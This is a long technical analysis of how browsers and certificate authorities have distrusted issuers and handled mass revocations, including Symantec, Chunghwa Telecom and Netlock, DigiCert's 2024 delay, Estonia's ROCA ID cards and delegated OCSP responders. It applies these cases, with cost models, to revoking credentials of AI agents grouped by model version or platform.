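In April 2018 Chrome began to refuse certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016. These had received less outside scrutiny because Google had required Symantec to record all its certificates in public logs only from June 2016 onward. In October 2018 Chrome began to refuse the rest. In between, websites could get replacements from DigiCert, which had bought Symantec's certificate business and had been issuing certificates from its own systems since December 2017.

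Symantec's customers could move to another authority before their old certificates stopped working, whereas DigiNotar's customers had to find one during the emergency. A staged removal like Symantec's is possible only if relying parties can tolerate the old credentials for some months. It would have made no sense if someone had been using Symantec's keys to attack users every day.

#### Exemptions for Apple and Google

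Apple and Google each ran intermediate issuers whose certificates came from Symantec's roots. Chrome exempted these issuers, because Apple and Google controlled the keys themselves and had their own audits. For a website certificate *c* under one of the old roots, the final rule was roughly

accept(*c*) = V(*c*) ∧ E(*I*)

where V means that the certificate passes the usual checks and E means that its intermediate issuer *I* is on the list of exemptions. E was true for every website under an exempt issuer and false for all the others.

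Google stood to gain from an exemption in its own browser, but the exemption was sound. The complaint was about Symantec's supervision of issuance, and Apple and Google issued their certificates themselves, with their own keys. DigiNotar's government issuer was not independent in this way, because DigiNotar ran it on the systems that the intruder had broken into.

Such exemptions depend on arrangements made before anything goes wrong. Suppose a root distrusted for careless supervision sits above two intermediate issuers for agents. A large retailer runs one with its own keys, and a hosting platform runs the other for thousands of small companies. A bank could exempt the retailer's issuer after checking its audits. It could not exempt one small bookkeeping company on the platform in the same way, because that company's agents share an issuer with those of the platform's other customers.

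Exemptions would also be wrong when a model version is dangerous, because the retailer's issuer might be well run and still have signed credentials for thousands of agents that use that version.

### Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025

On 30 May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from two authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites compliance failures, unkept promises to improve, and a lack of measurable progress after incidents, but does not accuse either authority of suffering a break-in. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a practitioner's commentary, adds that authorities in this position typically fix superficial causes and then repeat their mistakes.

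From version 139, Chrome rejects certificates from the affected roots if they were added to the public logs after 31 July 2025. Certificates logged by then keep working until they expire. Website operators had 62 days from the announcement to the cut-off to choose another authority. They could gain more time by renewing in July, since a certificate issued on the last day could be valid for up to 398 days, until early September 2026.

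Some public bodies probably had to make the change too, since the issuer names Google told operators to look for included that of Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan. Unlike the Dutch government in 2011, these bodies could replace their certificates at the next renewal.

#### How log timestamps enforce the cut-off

In 2015 Mozilla had to rely on a date that CNNIC wrote into its own certificates. Chrome now uses timestamps signed by public logs. As in APKI, the authority obtains these timestamps and puts them in the certificate. To get them, it sends the logs a draft containing the website's name and public key. When a user visits the website, Chrome verifies the timestamps with the logs' public keys and compares the earliest one with the cut-off date listed beside the root in its root store.

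If a certificate *c* has timestamps *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ and the cut-off is *C*, the rule is

accept(*c*) = V(*c*) ∧ min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ) ≤ *C*

V again stands for the usual checks, including the end date. Suppose Netlock issued a certificate on 20 August 2025 but wrote 20 July as its start date. The logs would still timestamp it 20 August, so Chrome would reject it.

Using the earliest timestamp protects a website that adds a later timestamp to an old certificate. But one false early timestamp would let a new certificate pass Chrome's check, so Chrome has to trust every log whose timestamps it accepts. An authority could also submit drafts in July and finish the certificates in August. It would gain little, because each draft fixes the website's name and key, and anyone watching the logs could see a sudden increase in drafts.

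Google required both authorities to keep following its rules after the announcement, for as long as their older certificates remained in use. It warned in Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) that it might otherwise remove them sooner or restrict the websites they could vouch for. Without this condition, an authority that had already lost its future business would have less reason to protect its remaining customers.

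Since version 128, Chrome has also had a setting that lets administrators simulate a cut-off for a chosen root and date before it takes effect. A similar test would help operators of agents find which connections depend on an issuer before anyone withdraws trust from it.

### Date cut-offs for agent credentials

A cut-off leaves existing credentials working for as long as they last. The last one can be accepted until

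*F* = *C* + *L*

where *C* is the cut-off and *L* is the longest life of a credential. For web certificates in 2025, *L* was 398 days. In the APKI proposal it is one hour by default and 24 hours at most.

APKI already requires a timestamp from a public log in every agent's certificate, so relying parties could apply the same rule as Chrome. But because the certificates last only one hour, operators would have much less time to adjust. If a bank set the cut-off at 10:00 today, every agent under that issuer, including harmless ones, would lose access by 11:00. To give operators the two months that Google gave websites, the bank would have to announce the cut-off two months ahead.

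#### Agents that are already causing harm

Refusing only credentials issued after a future date doesn't stop an agent that already has a valid one. Suppose a model version turns out to be draining customers' accounts, and its agents have credentials that last a year. If the cut-off were tomorrow, those agents could keep draining accounts until their credentials expired, while new agents, which may be harmless, couldn't start. To stop the draining, relying parties would also have to refuse the issuer's existing credentials, as browsers did with DigiNotar.

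With one-hour credentials the difference is smaller, but even an hour may be too long for agents that can make a payment every few seconds.

#### Setting the cut-off in the past

A cut-off date can also be set in the past, which would help if someone steals an issuer's key. Firefox used a limited version of this against DigiNotar. Users could click through the warning for a DigiNotar certificate dated before July 2011, but not for a later one. Mozilla chose the date because the evidence suggested that the intruder first tried to sign certificates on 2 July. Veditz acknowledged that an intruder who had created a signing certificate could have forged the dates, though investigators had found no sign of such a certificate.

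Log timestamps would remove that weakness. Suppose a thief steals an issuer's key at 09:00, and the operator discovers the theft at 11:00. If relying parties refuse every certificate with a timestamp after 09:00, the thief's certificates all fail, because no log will give them an earlier timestamp.

About one-sixth of the harmless agents, or 16,700, will have renewed their certificates in those two hours. They will lose access unless their software kept the previous certificate, which is still valid. The other 83,300 can continue while the operator sets up a new issuer, though the first of them will need a new certificate within about 12 hours. If certificates lasted only one hour, every agent would lose access under the same cut-off, because any certificate still valid at 11:00 would have been issued after 10:00.

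The example assumes that the operator knows when the theft happened. At DigiNotar, the intruder had altered the logs that would have shown the time. If the operator chose 09:00 as the cutoff but the theft happened at 07:00, certificates forged in those two hours would still be trusted.

#### What each method needs

| Method | What has to exist beforehand | When harmless holders lose access | What continues to work |
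|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything at once (DigiNotar) | A way to update relying parties quickly | Immediately | Only what relying parties have not yet blocked |
| Accept only listed certificates (CNNIC in Chrome) | A complete and honest list of existing certificates | When their certificate expires or the list ends | Everything on the list |
| Remove in stages, with exemptions (Symantec) | Another issuer to move to, and exempt issuers with their own keys and audits | At each announced stage | Everything under an exempt issuer |
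| Refuse new certificates after a date (Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock) | Timestamps from independent logs | When their certificate expires | Everything issued before the date |

A relying party could combine these methods. If a platform's issuer had been careless but nobody was attacking it, a bank could refuse credentials issued after a set date, exempt customers who ran their own issuers, and keep immediate removal in reserve. If thousands of the platform's agents were already stealing money, the bank would have little time to do anything but block the issuer.

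### One purpose for each hierarchy

In the four cases, browser makers tried to limit the damage after something had gone wrong. Google is also changing how authorities organise their issuers before problems occur. It now requires each hierarchy under a root in Chrome's root store to be used only for identifying websites and other servers.

Many older roots serve several purposes. The same root may stand above issuers of certificates used to identify websites, sign software, protect email, and identify the people or programs connecting to a server. A browser maker that wants to remove such a root because of a problem with website certificates has to consider whether other uses depend on it. A root that is important for another purpose may therefore be harder to remove from the web.

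Google included the change in its root policy in February 2025, after consulting the authorities. In Google's *Chrome Browser Update* (2025), it reported that 19 authorities had made 98 comments on the first draft and that eight had made 21 more on the second. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the following dates:

- From 15 June 2026, any newly disclosed intermediate issuer may serve only to identify servers. Google can phase out a hierarchy that breaks the rules, with a cut-off 90 days after it detects the violation.
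- From 15 March 2027, the certificates that websites receive must also be limited to that purpose.
- From 15 September 2027, an authority may normally have no more than two roots in Chrome.

Google enforces these phase-outs with the same log timestamps that it used against Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock. In some cases, it lets an authority keep a root with several purposes for longer if the authority applied for a replacement root before 15 June 2026.

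The policy also covers cases like that of MCS. An authority must give Google at least three weeks' notice and get its express approval before authorising an intermediate issuer that another organisation will run. Under this rule, CNNIC would have needed Google's approval in 2015 even for a 23-day test.

#### DigiCert's three roots

Three DigiCert roots did not meet the single-purpose rule because the issuers under them included some for signing software as well as some for websites. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026), last updated on 26 June, told customers that Chrome would remove all three on 1 July 2026. Website certificates issued before that date would remain trusted until they expired, but new ones would have to come from two other DigiCert roots.

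Certificates for signing software were not affected. When a user installs a signed program, the operating system or other software checks the signature without consulting Chrome's root store. A root can therefore be removed from Chrome's store and still be trusted elsewhere for another purpose.

It can be hard to tell which programs depend on which root store. DigiCert warned that some non-browser applications and mobile platforms use a browser's root store. Other programs accept only an issuer that a developer has written into the code, so they can fail when an authority moves to a new root. An operator of AI agents might discover such a dependency only when a connection stops working.

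Giving each purpose its own hierarchy limits what a relying party has to block, but it does not stop an intruder from moving between issuers on the same network. DigiNotar had separate issuers for websites and government services, and the intruder reached the servers for both.

#### Consequences for agents' certificates

An agent that presents a certificate to a bank is connecting to the bank's server, so it uses the certificate for client authentication. Google is separating this and other uses from website certificates. Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* lists client authentication, email and software signing among the uses that the rule excludes.

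Agents will therefore need certificates from hierarchies outside Chrome's root store. With separate hierarchies, a bank could distrust an issuer of agent certificates without making any website unreachable, and a browser maker could remove a web authority without disabling any agents. But the web's system for distrusting issuers won't automatically cover agents. Chrome passes client certificates to the server without checking whether their issuer is trusted, and Google leaves that decision to whoever runs the server. A bank that accepts agents by certificate has to keep its own list of trusted roots or follow one that someone else maintains, as shops do when they rely on Visa's or Mastercard's directory.

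## Mass revocations delayed by the harm they would cause

A browser maker that withdraws trust from an authority can leave existing certificates working until they expire, but an authority that has to revoke its own customers' certificates cannot. Even so, DigiCert and Estonia each delayed action that they had the technical means to take sooner. In July 2024 DigiCert took almost five days to finish a revocation that was due within 24 hours, because many customers could not replace their certificates in time. In 2017 Estonia let people keep using about 760,000 identity cards with a known flaw for two months while it prepared a way to renew them.

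### Revocation deadlines

The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and software makers, sets the deadlines for revoking website certificates in its Baseline Requirements. A certificate authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours in the more serious cases and within five days in the others. It has seven days to revoke an intermediate issuer's certificate.

Google states in its root policy that no single organisation, including Google, has the power to grant exceptions to these deadlines. A certificate authority that misses a deadline must publish an incident report, and browser makers can consider the failure when deciding whether to keep trusting that authority.

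### DigiCert, July 2024

Before DigiCert issues a certificate for a website, it checks that the customer controls the domain. In one method, DigiCert gives the customer a random value, the customer adds it to the domain's public records, and DigiCert looks it up. In one version, the value becomes part of a domain name and must begin with an underscore so that it cannot match a real domain.

DigiCert (2024) explains that it began redesigning its validation software in August 2019. One path through the new system no longer added the underscore, and DigiCert did not test for it. The omission affected about 0.4% of the relevant domain validations. DigiCert restored the underscore by accident in June 2024, and found the old error only after an outsider asked about random values and other Forum members suggested a second review.

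The risk was tiny because the random value had at least 2¹⁵⁰ possibilities. But under the Baseline Requirements, an authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours if it has evidence that the domain check is unreliable, however small the risk.

DigiCert had to revoke 83,267 website certificates, according to the company's report on the delay, posted in Mozilla's public incident tracker (Rowley, 2024, *DigiCert*). They belonged to 6,807 customers, according to an alert from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre.

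| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert files a preliminary report of the error |
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert has a list of affected certificates and gives customers 24 hours |
| 30 July, 19:01 | A US court forbids DigiCert to revoke one customer's certificate |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to allow up to 120 hours |
| 1 August | DigiCert postpones all revocations to 3 August, except for customers who have finished replacing their certificates |
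| 3 August, 19:30 | DigiCert revokes the remaining website certificates |
| 9 August, 21:48 | DigiCert finishes revoking 1,308 email certificates with the same error |

DigiCert started the 24-hour clock at 22:36 on 29 July, when it had the list of affected certificates. Revoking the website certificates took just under 117 hours from then, or 137 from the preliminary report. Compiling the list took 20 of those 137 hours, partly because the staff with access to the data were not readily available. A critic in the tracker pointed out that starting the clock only once the search ends would reward an authority for searching slowly. Any deadline for revoking a class of agents would also need a defined starting point.

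Even after 3 August, relying parties did not all learn of the revocation at once. DigiCert (2024) expected its revocation lists and status service to take up to four hours to show the change.

#### Appeals from critical infrastructure

On 30 July, DigiCert (2024) announced that some customers who ran critical infrastructure could not replace all their certificates in time without interrupting critical services. The US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of temporary disruption to websites, services and applications in its alert *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024). Neither notice named a service at risk, so it is hard to judge how much harm revoking the certificates within 24 hours would have done.

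DigiCert consulted the browser makers before it decided. Google replied that it could not grant an exception and that DigiCert was in the best position to weigh the risks. Google accepted that customers faced real difficulty, with major implications for critical infrastructure, and said the delay alone would not be a reason to penalise DigiCert.

#### The court order

Alegeus Technologies runs websites that US companies use to administer employee benefits. According to heise online's *DigiCert*, Alegeus sued DigiCert for breach of contract in a federal court in Utah on 30 July and asked for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant without first hearing the other side.

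CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025), a set of slides about the case, lists what an applicant has to show:

- it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- it is likely to win the case;
- the balance of hardship favours it;
- the order is in the public interest.

The court granted the order about an hour after Alegeus applied. DigiCert's terms allowed it to revoke certificates without notice, but its lawyers say the court did not have to consult the contract first. The order forbade revocation for seven days or until a hearing, whichever came sooner. DigiCert helped Alegeus replace its certificates instead of contesting the order. On 2 August the companies jointly asked the court to lift the order, and the court did so the next day.

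According to DigiCert, the order covered a single certificate, so it cannot by itself explain why DigiCert also postponed revoking the other 83,266. DigiCert says it did so because of the needs of critical infrastructure, and adds that once it had made an exception for one customer, many others asked for the same.

One critic argued that DigiCert should have revoked all the affected certificates before telling anyone. This would have left no time for a lawsuit, but it would also have left 6,807 customers no time to replace their certificates. Another critic warned that if such lawsuits became common, browser makers might shorten the revocation deadline so much that no customer could get to court in time.

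The operator of a harmless agent could seek a similar order against an agent issuer. The order would not normally stop a relying party, such as a bank, from protecting itself by distrusting that issuer.

#### Sorting the urgent cases from the rest

DigiCert first tried to limit the extension to customers who needed it. The others had until 19:30 UTC on 31 July. But DigiCert had kept no record of which customers had a good reason to need more time, because it had intended to refuse every request.

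Customers then reported exceptional circumstances in large numbers. Reviewing their claims took time away from helping them replace certificates, and on 1 August DigiCert stopped the reviews. It never worked out how many claims were justified. The most common reason given was a lack of time. DigiCert did not consider this valid, but those customers got the extension too.

An agent issuer would face the same problem if it tried to exempt hospitals or payroll services during an emergency. It would have to identify them beforehand, while it still had time to check their claims.

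#### Why customers could not replace their certificates

DigiCert sent notices by email and phone and posted them on its website and in customers' accounts. Some customers said they never received the email, and others thought it was a phishing attempt. Most affected customers replaced certificates by hand. Some who used automatic renewal could not meet the deadline either.

DigiCert's remedy was to adopt ARI, a protocol that lets an issuer tell a customer's software to renew certificates early. This would help customers who already renew automatically, but a critic pointed out that most do not and would benefit little.

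Agents that already fetch short-lived credentials would be easier to supply with new ones. But operators of agents on a dangerous model version would first have to test them on another model. That could take much longer than replacing a certificate for the same website, which was all DigiCert's customers had to do.

Ryan Dickson of Google's root programme suggested that a certificate authority could avoid some revocations by checking control of a domain by three methods when it issues a certificate. If one method later turned out to be faulty, the other two would still support the certificate. An agent issuer could similarly record two independent pieces of evidence about which model an agent runs. This would protect harmless agents from revocation when a check was faulty, but not when the model itself was faulty.

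### Estonia's identity cards, 2017

Estonian identity cards contain a chip with private keys, which people use to log in to services and sign documents. In 2017 researchers found a flaw, known as ROCA, in chips made by Infineon. The flaw let an attacker calculate a card's private key from its public key and impersonate the holder without having the card.

The state learned of this from an international group of researchers. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) says that neither the suppliers nor the official international channels had warned the state. The Authority thought those channels were designed for incidents that had already caused harm, and so were poorly suited to a flaw that nobody had yet exploited.

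#### Why the state did not revoke at once

Estonia announced the problem in early September. According to The Register's *Kurat võtku! Estonia identifies security risk in almost 750,000 ID cards* (2017), the government considered the risk theoretical, knew of no misuse, and told people the cards were still safe to use.

Revocation would have been very disruptive because close to 5,000 public and private services relied on the card. The Authority says that for most of them, meeting in person and signing on paper was no longer an acceptable alternative. The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people, and there was not yet a way to repair them.

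The state first took the smaller step of closing its public database of the cards' public keys. Since the attack starts from a public key, this made it harder to collect targets, but it could not protect cards whose keys had already been copied.

Police officials also told the news agency BNS in advance that if anyone proved able to crack even one card, they would have to go further and revoke the certificates of all 750,000 or so, according to a report in the Estonian-American newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna. A rule like this is clear, but a thief who cracked a card and kept quiet would not have triggered it.

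#### Remote renewal

The Authority used the time to develop a repair with SK ID Solutions, which issues the cards' certificates, and other Estonian companies. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), the new software avoided the flaw, so the physical cards did not have to be replaced. This was possible partly because the cards' built-in software already included several cryptographic libraries. Cardholders could renew their certificates at a police service point or from any computer with an internet connection and a card reader.

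#### Suspension, then revocation

On Friday 3 November, the Police and Border Guard Board suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reported that the prime minister justified the suspension by saying the flaw had attracted more attention because it had turned out to affect cards and computers around the world. Attacks were also getting cheaper. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange thought graphics cards might cut the average energy cost of breaking one 2,048-bit key to $2,000.

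Estonia's government blocked the certificates about two months after the first announcement. It still knew of no identity theft, but its security agencies by then considered the threat real, according to a statement in Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates of 760,000 ID* (2017).

SC Magazine's *Estonia suspends national 760000 ID cards found prone to encryption vulnerability* reported that cardholders could not use the card to vote online, bank or collect electronic prescriptions until they renewed. The cards remained valid as identity documents.

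About 330,000 people renewed their ID cards in the five weeks after the suspension. According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), people had renewed 494,000 cards in total by the end of March 2018, or 95% of the cards used electronically. As of 1 April, the state had revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 cards.

Based on these figures, about 520,000 of the flawed cards were used electronically, and only about 26,000 of those had not been renewed. So more than 90% of the 300,000 revocations probably affected people who did not use the card's electronic functions. Because Estonia waited until most active users had renewed, it could revoke a large class of credentials while disrupting comparatively few people.

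The Authority credits this partly to its ability to suspend certificates, whereas other countries had to revoke theirs. Suspension protected services from forged logins while people were still renewing their certificates.

#### A class defined by a shared chip

The affected cards shared a chip, much as a class of agents could share a model version. Estonia could identify the cards easily because it had issued them all, between 16 October 2014 and 25 October 2017, and cards issued earlier had a different chip. A bank would have no record of which agents used a particular model version.

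Estonia could also act only on its own cards. The Authority estimates that at least a billion chips had the flaw, including some in ten other countries' identity documents and some in laptops and access cards. No issuer had authority over all of them, so each country and company had to decide for itself what to do.

### When to stop waiting

Waiting allows harmless users to obtain replacements but gives attackers more time. As a simple model, let *h* be the expected harm from leaving the class active for an hour, *u*(*T*) the number of harmless agents still without a replacement after *T* hours, and *c* the cost of cutting off one of them. If the issuer revokes after *T* hours, the total cost is

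*C*(*T*) = *hT* + *c* × *u*(*T*)

Once replacement is under way, waiting another hour is worthwhile if cutting off the agents that will move in that hour would do more harm than is expected from the delay. If *r* agents move in an hour, cutting off each one does harm *c*, and the expected harm from an hour's delay is *h*, the condition is *cr* > *h*.

In the APKI example, 20,000 agents run a dangerous model version. If nearly all of them are harmless, operators can move 4,000 an hour to another version, and each agent cut off too early costs $20, then immediate revocation costs $400,000. Waiting five hours avoids that loss, but the harm continues in the meantime. The two choices cost the same when *h* is $80,000 an hour. If the dangerous agents are stealing $10,000 an hour, waiting is better because it costs only $50,000. At $500,000 an hour, waiting costs $2.5 million, so immediate revocation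 is better.

The rate of replacement matters as much as the danger in deciding how long to delay a mass revocation. In Estonia, people renewed about 66,000 cards a week in the first five weeks after the suspension, and at most about 10,000 a week from then until the end of March. Once the rate has fallen that far, most people who still haven't renewed probably never will, so further delay helps them little.

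However, an issuer would find it hard to estimate *h* honestly, because it loses customers when it revokes and usually loses nothing when a relying party is defrauded. This conflict of interest is a good argument for fixed deadlines. Under Mozilla's guidance at the time of the DigiCert case, a certificate authority could not justify a delay with its own opinion that a faulty certificate posed no security risk.

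The drawback of a fixed deadline is that it applies equally to a missing underscore and a stolen key. DigiCert's certificates were almost certainly harmless, and revoking them within 24 hours would have caused real disruption for very little protection. But if certificate authorities could decide such cases themselves, customers would have less reason to prepare for serious ones.

### Revoked issuers that could declare themselves valid

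DigiCert and Estonia could at least be sure that their revocations would take effect. In July 2020, Sleevi (2020) warned in *The curious case of the Dangerous Delegated Responder Cert* that revoking many intermediate issuers could not be relied on to take effect. He counted about 293 certificates that wrongly carried permission to sign status answers on behalf of the issuer above them. Most looked like ordinary intermediate issuers, and a little more than a third of the 293 were already revoked.

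An authority may authorise a separate service to tell relying parties whether a certificate is still valid. The mistake gave the same power to issuers that were only supposed to sign certificates. DigiCert (2020) traced it to software that required an issuer to hold every permission that appeared in the certificates beneath it. To authorise a status service under an intermediate issuer, authorities had put the permission in the issuer's own certificate, which allowed the issuer itself to report whether certificates were valid.

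Suppose the root in the bank example makes this mistake, and a thief steals the platform's intermediate key.

1. The root revokes the intermediate issuer.
2. An agent under that issuer contacts the bank, and the bank asks whether the issuer is still valid.
3. The thief intercepts the question and returns the answer "good", signed with the stolen key.
4. The bank's software finds that the signature is correct and that the root has authorised this key to sign status answers. It accepts the answer.

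The bank could check whether the signer of the answer has been revoked, but this repeats the check it just made, and the thief can answer it again. The thief can also declare any other issuer under the same root valid, including one that the root revoked for a different reason. In one real case, Microsoft's intermediate issuer could sign answers about any certificate issued by a DigiCert root.

A relying party can avoid the problem by reading the root's revocation list, because the thief cannot sign that list, or by following a browser maker's list of blocked issuers. Sleevi noted that such a list would protect Firefox but not other software. He therefore argued that authorities should also destroy the issuers' private keys, in front of witnesses who could confirm it.

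Once the key is destroyed, its owner cannot use it to sign false answers and no one can steal it. But a thief who already has a copy can still use it, so relying parties would have to block the issuer themselves or wait for its certificate to expire.

#### What delayed the work

The Baseline Requirements gave the certificate authorities seven days to revoke the issuers. Goodwin (2020), in *Revocation of Misissued OCSP-Signing Intermediates*, warned website operators that every certificate beneath a revoked issuer would lose trust, so they would urgently need replacements. An issuer also can't be used again once its key is destroyed, so the authority must first move every customer to another issuer.

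Some authorities also disputed the danger. DigiCert argued that the mistake did not affect security where one organisation ran both the root and the intermediate issuer, since it could already sign status answers for both. This is right as long as nobody steals the intermediate key. But that key is normally on a networked server, while the root key is offline, so a break-in at one intermediate issuer would have let the attacker forge status answers for all the others under the root.

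More than four months after Sleevi's warning, Amiet and Nicoulin (2020) were still proposing an alternative remedy in *A Solution to the Dangerous Delegated Responder Certificate Problem*, comparing it with the original on security, time and cost. The pandemic may also have slowed some authorities. *WISeKey*, the incident record Sleevi opened for one of them, is labelled "covid-19".

The safest rule for agents is that an issuer for a model or platform can never sign answers about whether it has itself been revoked. Relying parties' software should also reject any such answer, in case a root mistakenly gives an issuer that ability.

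### Plans and tests for mass revocation

After the DigiCert case, Mozilla and then the CA/Browser Forum began requiring authorities to prepare for mass revocation. In *MRSP 3.0*, Wilson (2025) announced that every authority in Mozilla's programme needed a plan by 1 September 2025. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) extended the requirement to all publicly trusted authorities that issue website certificates. Voting closed on 22 July 2025, with 29 authorities in favour and one, Entrust, abstaining. Since 1 December 2025, each authority has had to state publicly that it has a plan, tests it every year and learns from the results.

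The new rule, *Mass Revocation Plans*, lists nine things a plan must cover, including measurable conditions for starting the plan, up-to-date contact details for customers, target times for each stage, and a division between automated and manual work. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* offers a template with sample thresholds of 100 certificates or 1% of the authority's active certificates. The 83,267 certificates in DigiCert's case would have far exceeded the first threshold.

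#### Whether to test on live certificates

Mozilla at first considered requiring "fire drills" in which authorities would revoke certificates that customers were using. One authority in *MRSP 3.0*, the public discussion of Mozilla's proposals, objected that its contracts allowed it to revoke certificates for security or compliance but not for practice. Google also opposed the drills.

The final rule forbids tests that revoke active customers' certificates. Authorities can instead discuss an imagined incident, run simulations or use separate test systems. An authority can learn this way whether its staff know their roles and how fast it can compile a list, which took DigiCert 20 hours, but not whether customers will read the warning and replace their certificates. Customers' failure to do so was the main cause of the delay in 2024.

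#### The position in 2026

Mozilla aligned its requirements with the Forum's on 1 July 2026, according to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI*. An authority's annual audit now covers its plan. The authority can keep the plan private, so customers and relying parties cannot judge whether it would work. For audit periods beginning in July 2027 or later, Mozilla will also require a detailed auditor's report on each authority's controls, and Mozilla can ask to see this report.

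Google is working on the replacement problem more directly. From 15 March 2027, authorities in Chrome's root store must be able to issue and renew every type of website certificate automatically. They must also keep test certificates on public websites and renew them automatically at least every 30 days. Customers may still choose to replace their certificates by hand.

Agent issuers could test more realistically than web authorities because they can suspend credentials. An issuer could ask operators to agree in their contracts to a yearly exercise in which it suspends a small group of low-risk agents for ten minutes at an announced time. The exercise would show which relying parties noticed, which operators had a substitute ready, and which agents kept working because nobody was checking their credentials.

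## Choosing what each issuer covers

DigiCert could list every certificate with the missing underscore, and Estonia could list every card with the flawed chip. But an agent issuer may know only that some of the agents in a class are stealing money. It can revoke the whole class at once, or leave it running while investigators look for the harmful agents. Which choice does less harm depends partly on how agents were grouped into classes long before. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

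### The cost of revoking a whole class

Suppose a class has *n* agents, of which *m* are harmful, and each harmful agent causes losses of *h* an hour. Finding and revoking the harmful agents singly takes *t* hours longer than revoking the class. Each harmless agent is worth *v* an hour to its operator, who needs *R* hours to get a replacement working. Revoking the class costs less if

*m* × *h* × *t* > (*n* − *m*) × *v* × *R*

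The left side is the loss that revoking the class prevents, and the right side is the cost of the collateral shutdown.

Suppose ten agents in a class of 2,000 are harmful, and finding them takes six hours longer than revoking the whole class. Each harmful agent steals $5,000 an hour, so the ten would steal $300,000 in that time. Revoking the class would also shut down the 1,990 harmless agents, each worth $20 an hour, until they are replaced. If replacements take 24 hours, the shutdown costs $955,200, so the issuer should search for the ten. If replacements take four hours, it costs $159,200, so the issuer should revoke the class. The two choices cost the same when replacements take about seven and a half hours.

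The number of harmful agents also matters. If replacements take 24 hours, revoking the class is worthwhile only when at least 32 of the 2,000 agents are harmful, but the threshold drops to six if replacements take four hours.

The search time *t* has to be an average over the harmful agents. If investigators find the ten agents at regular intervals, the last after six hours, the average is only 3.3 hours and they steal $165,000. Revoking the class with four-hour replacements would then save less than $6,000, which is well within the error of any such estimate.

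#### False alarms

The inequality assumes that the harmful agents exist. If the alarm is genuine with probability *q*, and otherwise all *n* agents are harmless, the condition becomes

*q* × *m* × *h* × *t* > (*n* − *q* × *m*) × *v* × *R*

If replacements take four hours, the issuer should revoke only if it is at least 53% sure. If they take 24 hours, it should not revoke even if it is certain.

A suspension lowers the bar, because the issuer can lift it without replacing any credentials. Suppose investigators can recognise a false alarm within half an hour. Suspending all 2,000 agents for that long costs $20,000. If the alarm is genuine, the issuer turns the suspension into a revocation and the shutdown costs $159,200 as before. Suspending the class is then worthwhile if

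*q* × 300,000 > *q* × 159,200 + (1 − *q*) × 20,000

This is true whenever *q* is above about 12%, so an issuer that can suspend can act on much weaker evidence than one that can only revoke.

#### Rare, very large losses

An average hourly loss can leave out a small chance of disaster. If there is a 1% chance that one of the ten agents will cause $100 million of damage during the search, the expected loss rises by $1 million. The left side becomes $1.3 million, and revoking the class is worthwhile even with 24-hour replacements. At 0.5%, the left side becomes $800,000, and revoking is not worthwhile. Nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 0.5%, so the calculation can't settle these cases. An issuer can still decide beforehand which kinds of harm, such as interference with a power grid, justify revocation at almost any cost.

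A shutdown can also cause a disaster, for example if one of the harmless agents orders medicines for a hospital. Counting only the possible disaster on the left would make every class revocation look justified.

### Dividing a class into smaller ones

An issuer can reduce the right side of the inequality by dividing the 2,000 agents among *k* equal classes, each with its own intermediate issuer. If *m* harmful agents fall at random among the classes, the expected number of classes with at least one of them is

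*k* × (1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*m*)

The term (1 − 1/*k*)^*m* is the probability that none of the *m* agents falls in a particular class. The table uses this formula for ten harmful agents and 24-hour replacements.

| Number of classes | Agents in each | Classes affected | Harmless agents stopped | Cost of the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 1,990 | $955,200 |
| 10 | 200 | 6.5 | 1,293 | about $620,000 |
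| 50 | 40 | 9.1 | 356 | about $171,000 |
| 200 | 10 | 9.8 | 88 | about $42,000 |

With 50 classes, the shutdown costs less than the $300,000 the ten agents would steal. But investigators have to trace at least nine of the ten harmful agents to know which nine classes to revoke. By then the search is almost over, and they could revoke those agents individually. Smaller classes therefore help little against harmful agents scattered at random.

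They don't help with widespread harm either. If 200 of the 2,000 agents are harmful, about 49 of the 50 classes contain at least one of them, so revoking those classes stops nearly every agent.

Dividing agents among issuers helps most when the harmful agents all belong to one class. Suppose all ten harmful agents run on the same platform, and that platform has its own issuer. Investigators need to trace only one of the ten to know which issuer to revoke. Revoking it stops the other nine, along with 30 harmless agents on the platform. If replacement credentials take 24 hours, the interruption to those 30 costs $14,400.

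An issuer should group agents by what they are likely to share when they fail, such as the model version, the platform, or the operator's signing system. Grouping them alphabetically or by sign-up date would create the same number of classes and keys to protect, with almost none of the benefit.

### Choosing which level goes on top

Agents can share a model version or a platform, and a tree of issuers has to put one above the other. Suppose 40 platforms each offer the same five model versions, and each of the 200 combinations has ten agents and its own issuer at the bottom of the tree.

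If a hierarchy covers five model versions on 40 platforms and the platform issuers are on top, each has five version issuers beneath it. Stopping a platform then takes one revocation, but stopping a version takes 40, one under each platform. If the version issuers are on top, stopping a version takes one revocation and stopping a platform takes five.

Which order needs fewer revocations depends on which kind of fault is more common. If there are *p* platform faults a year and *f* version faults, the yearly totals are

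- platforms on top: *p* + 40*f*
- versions on top: 5*p* + *f*

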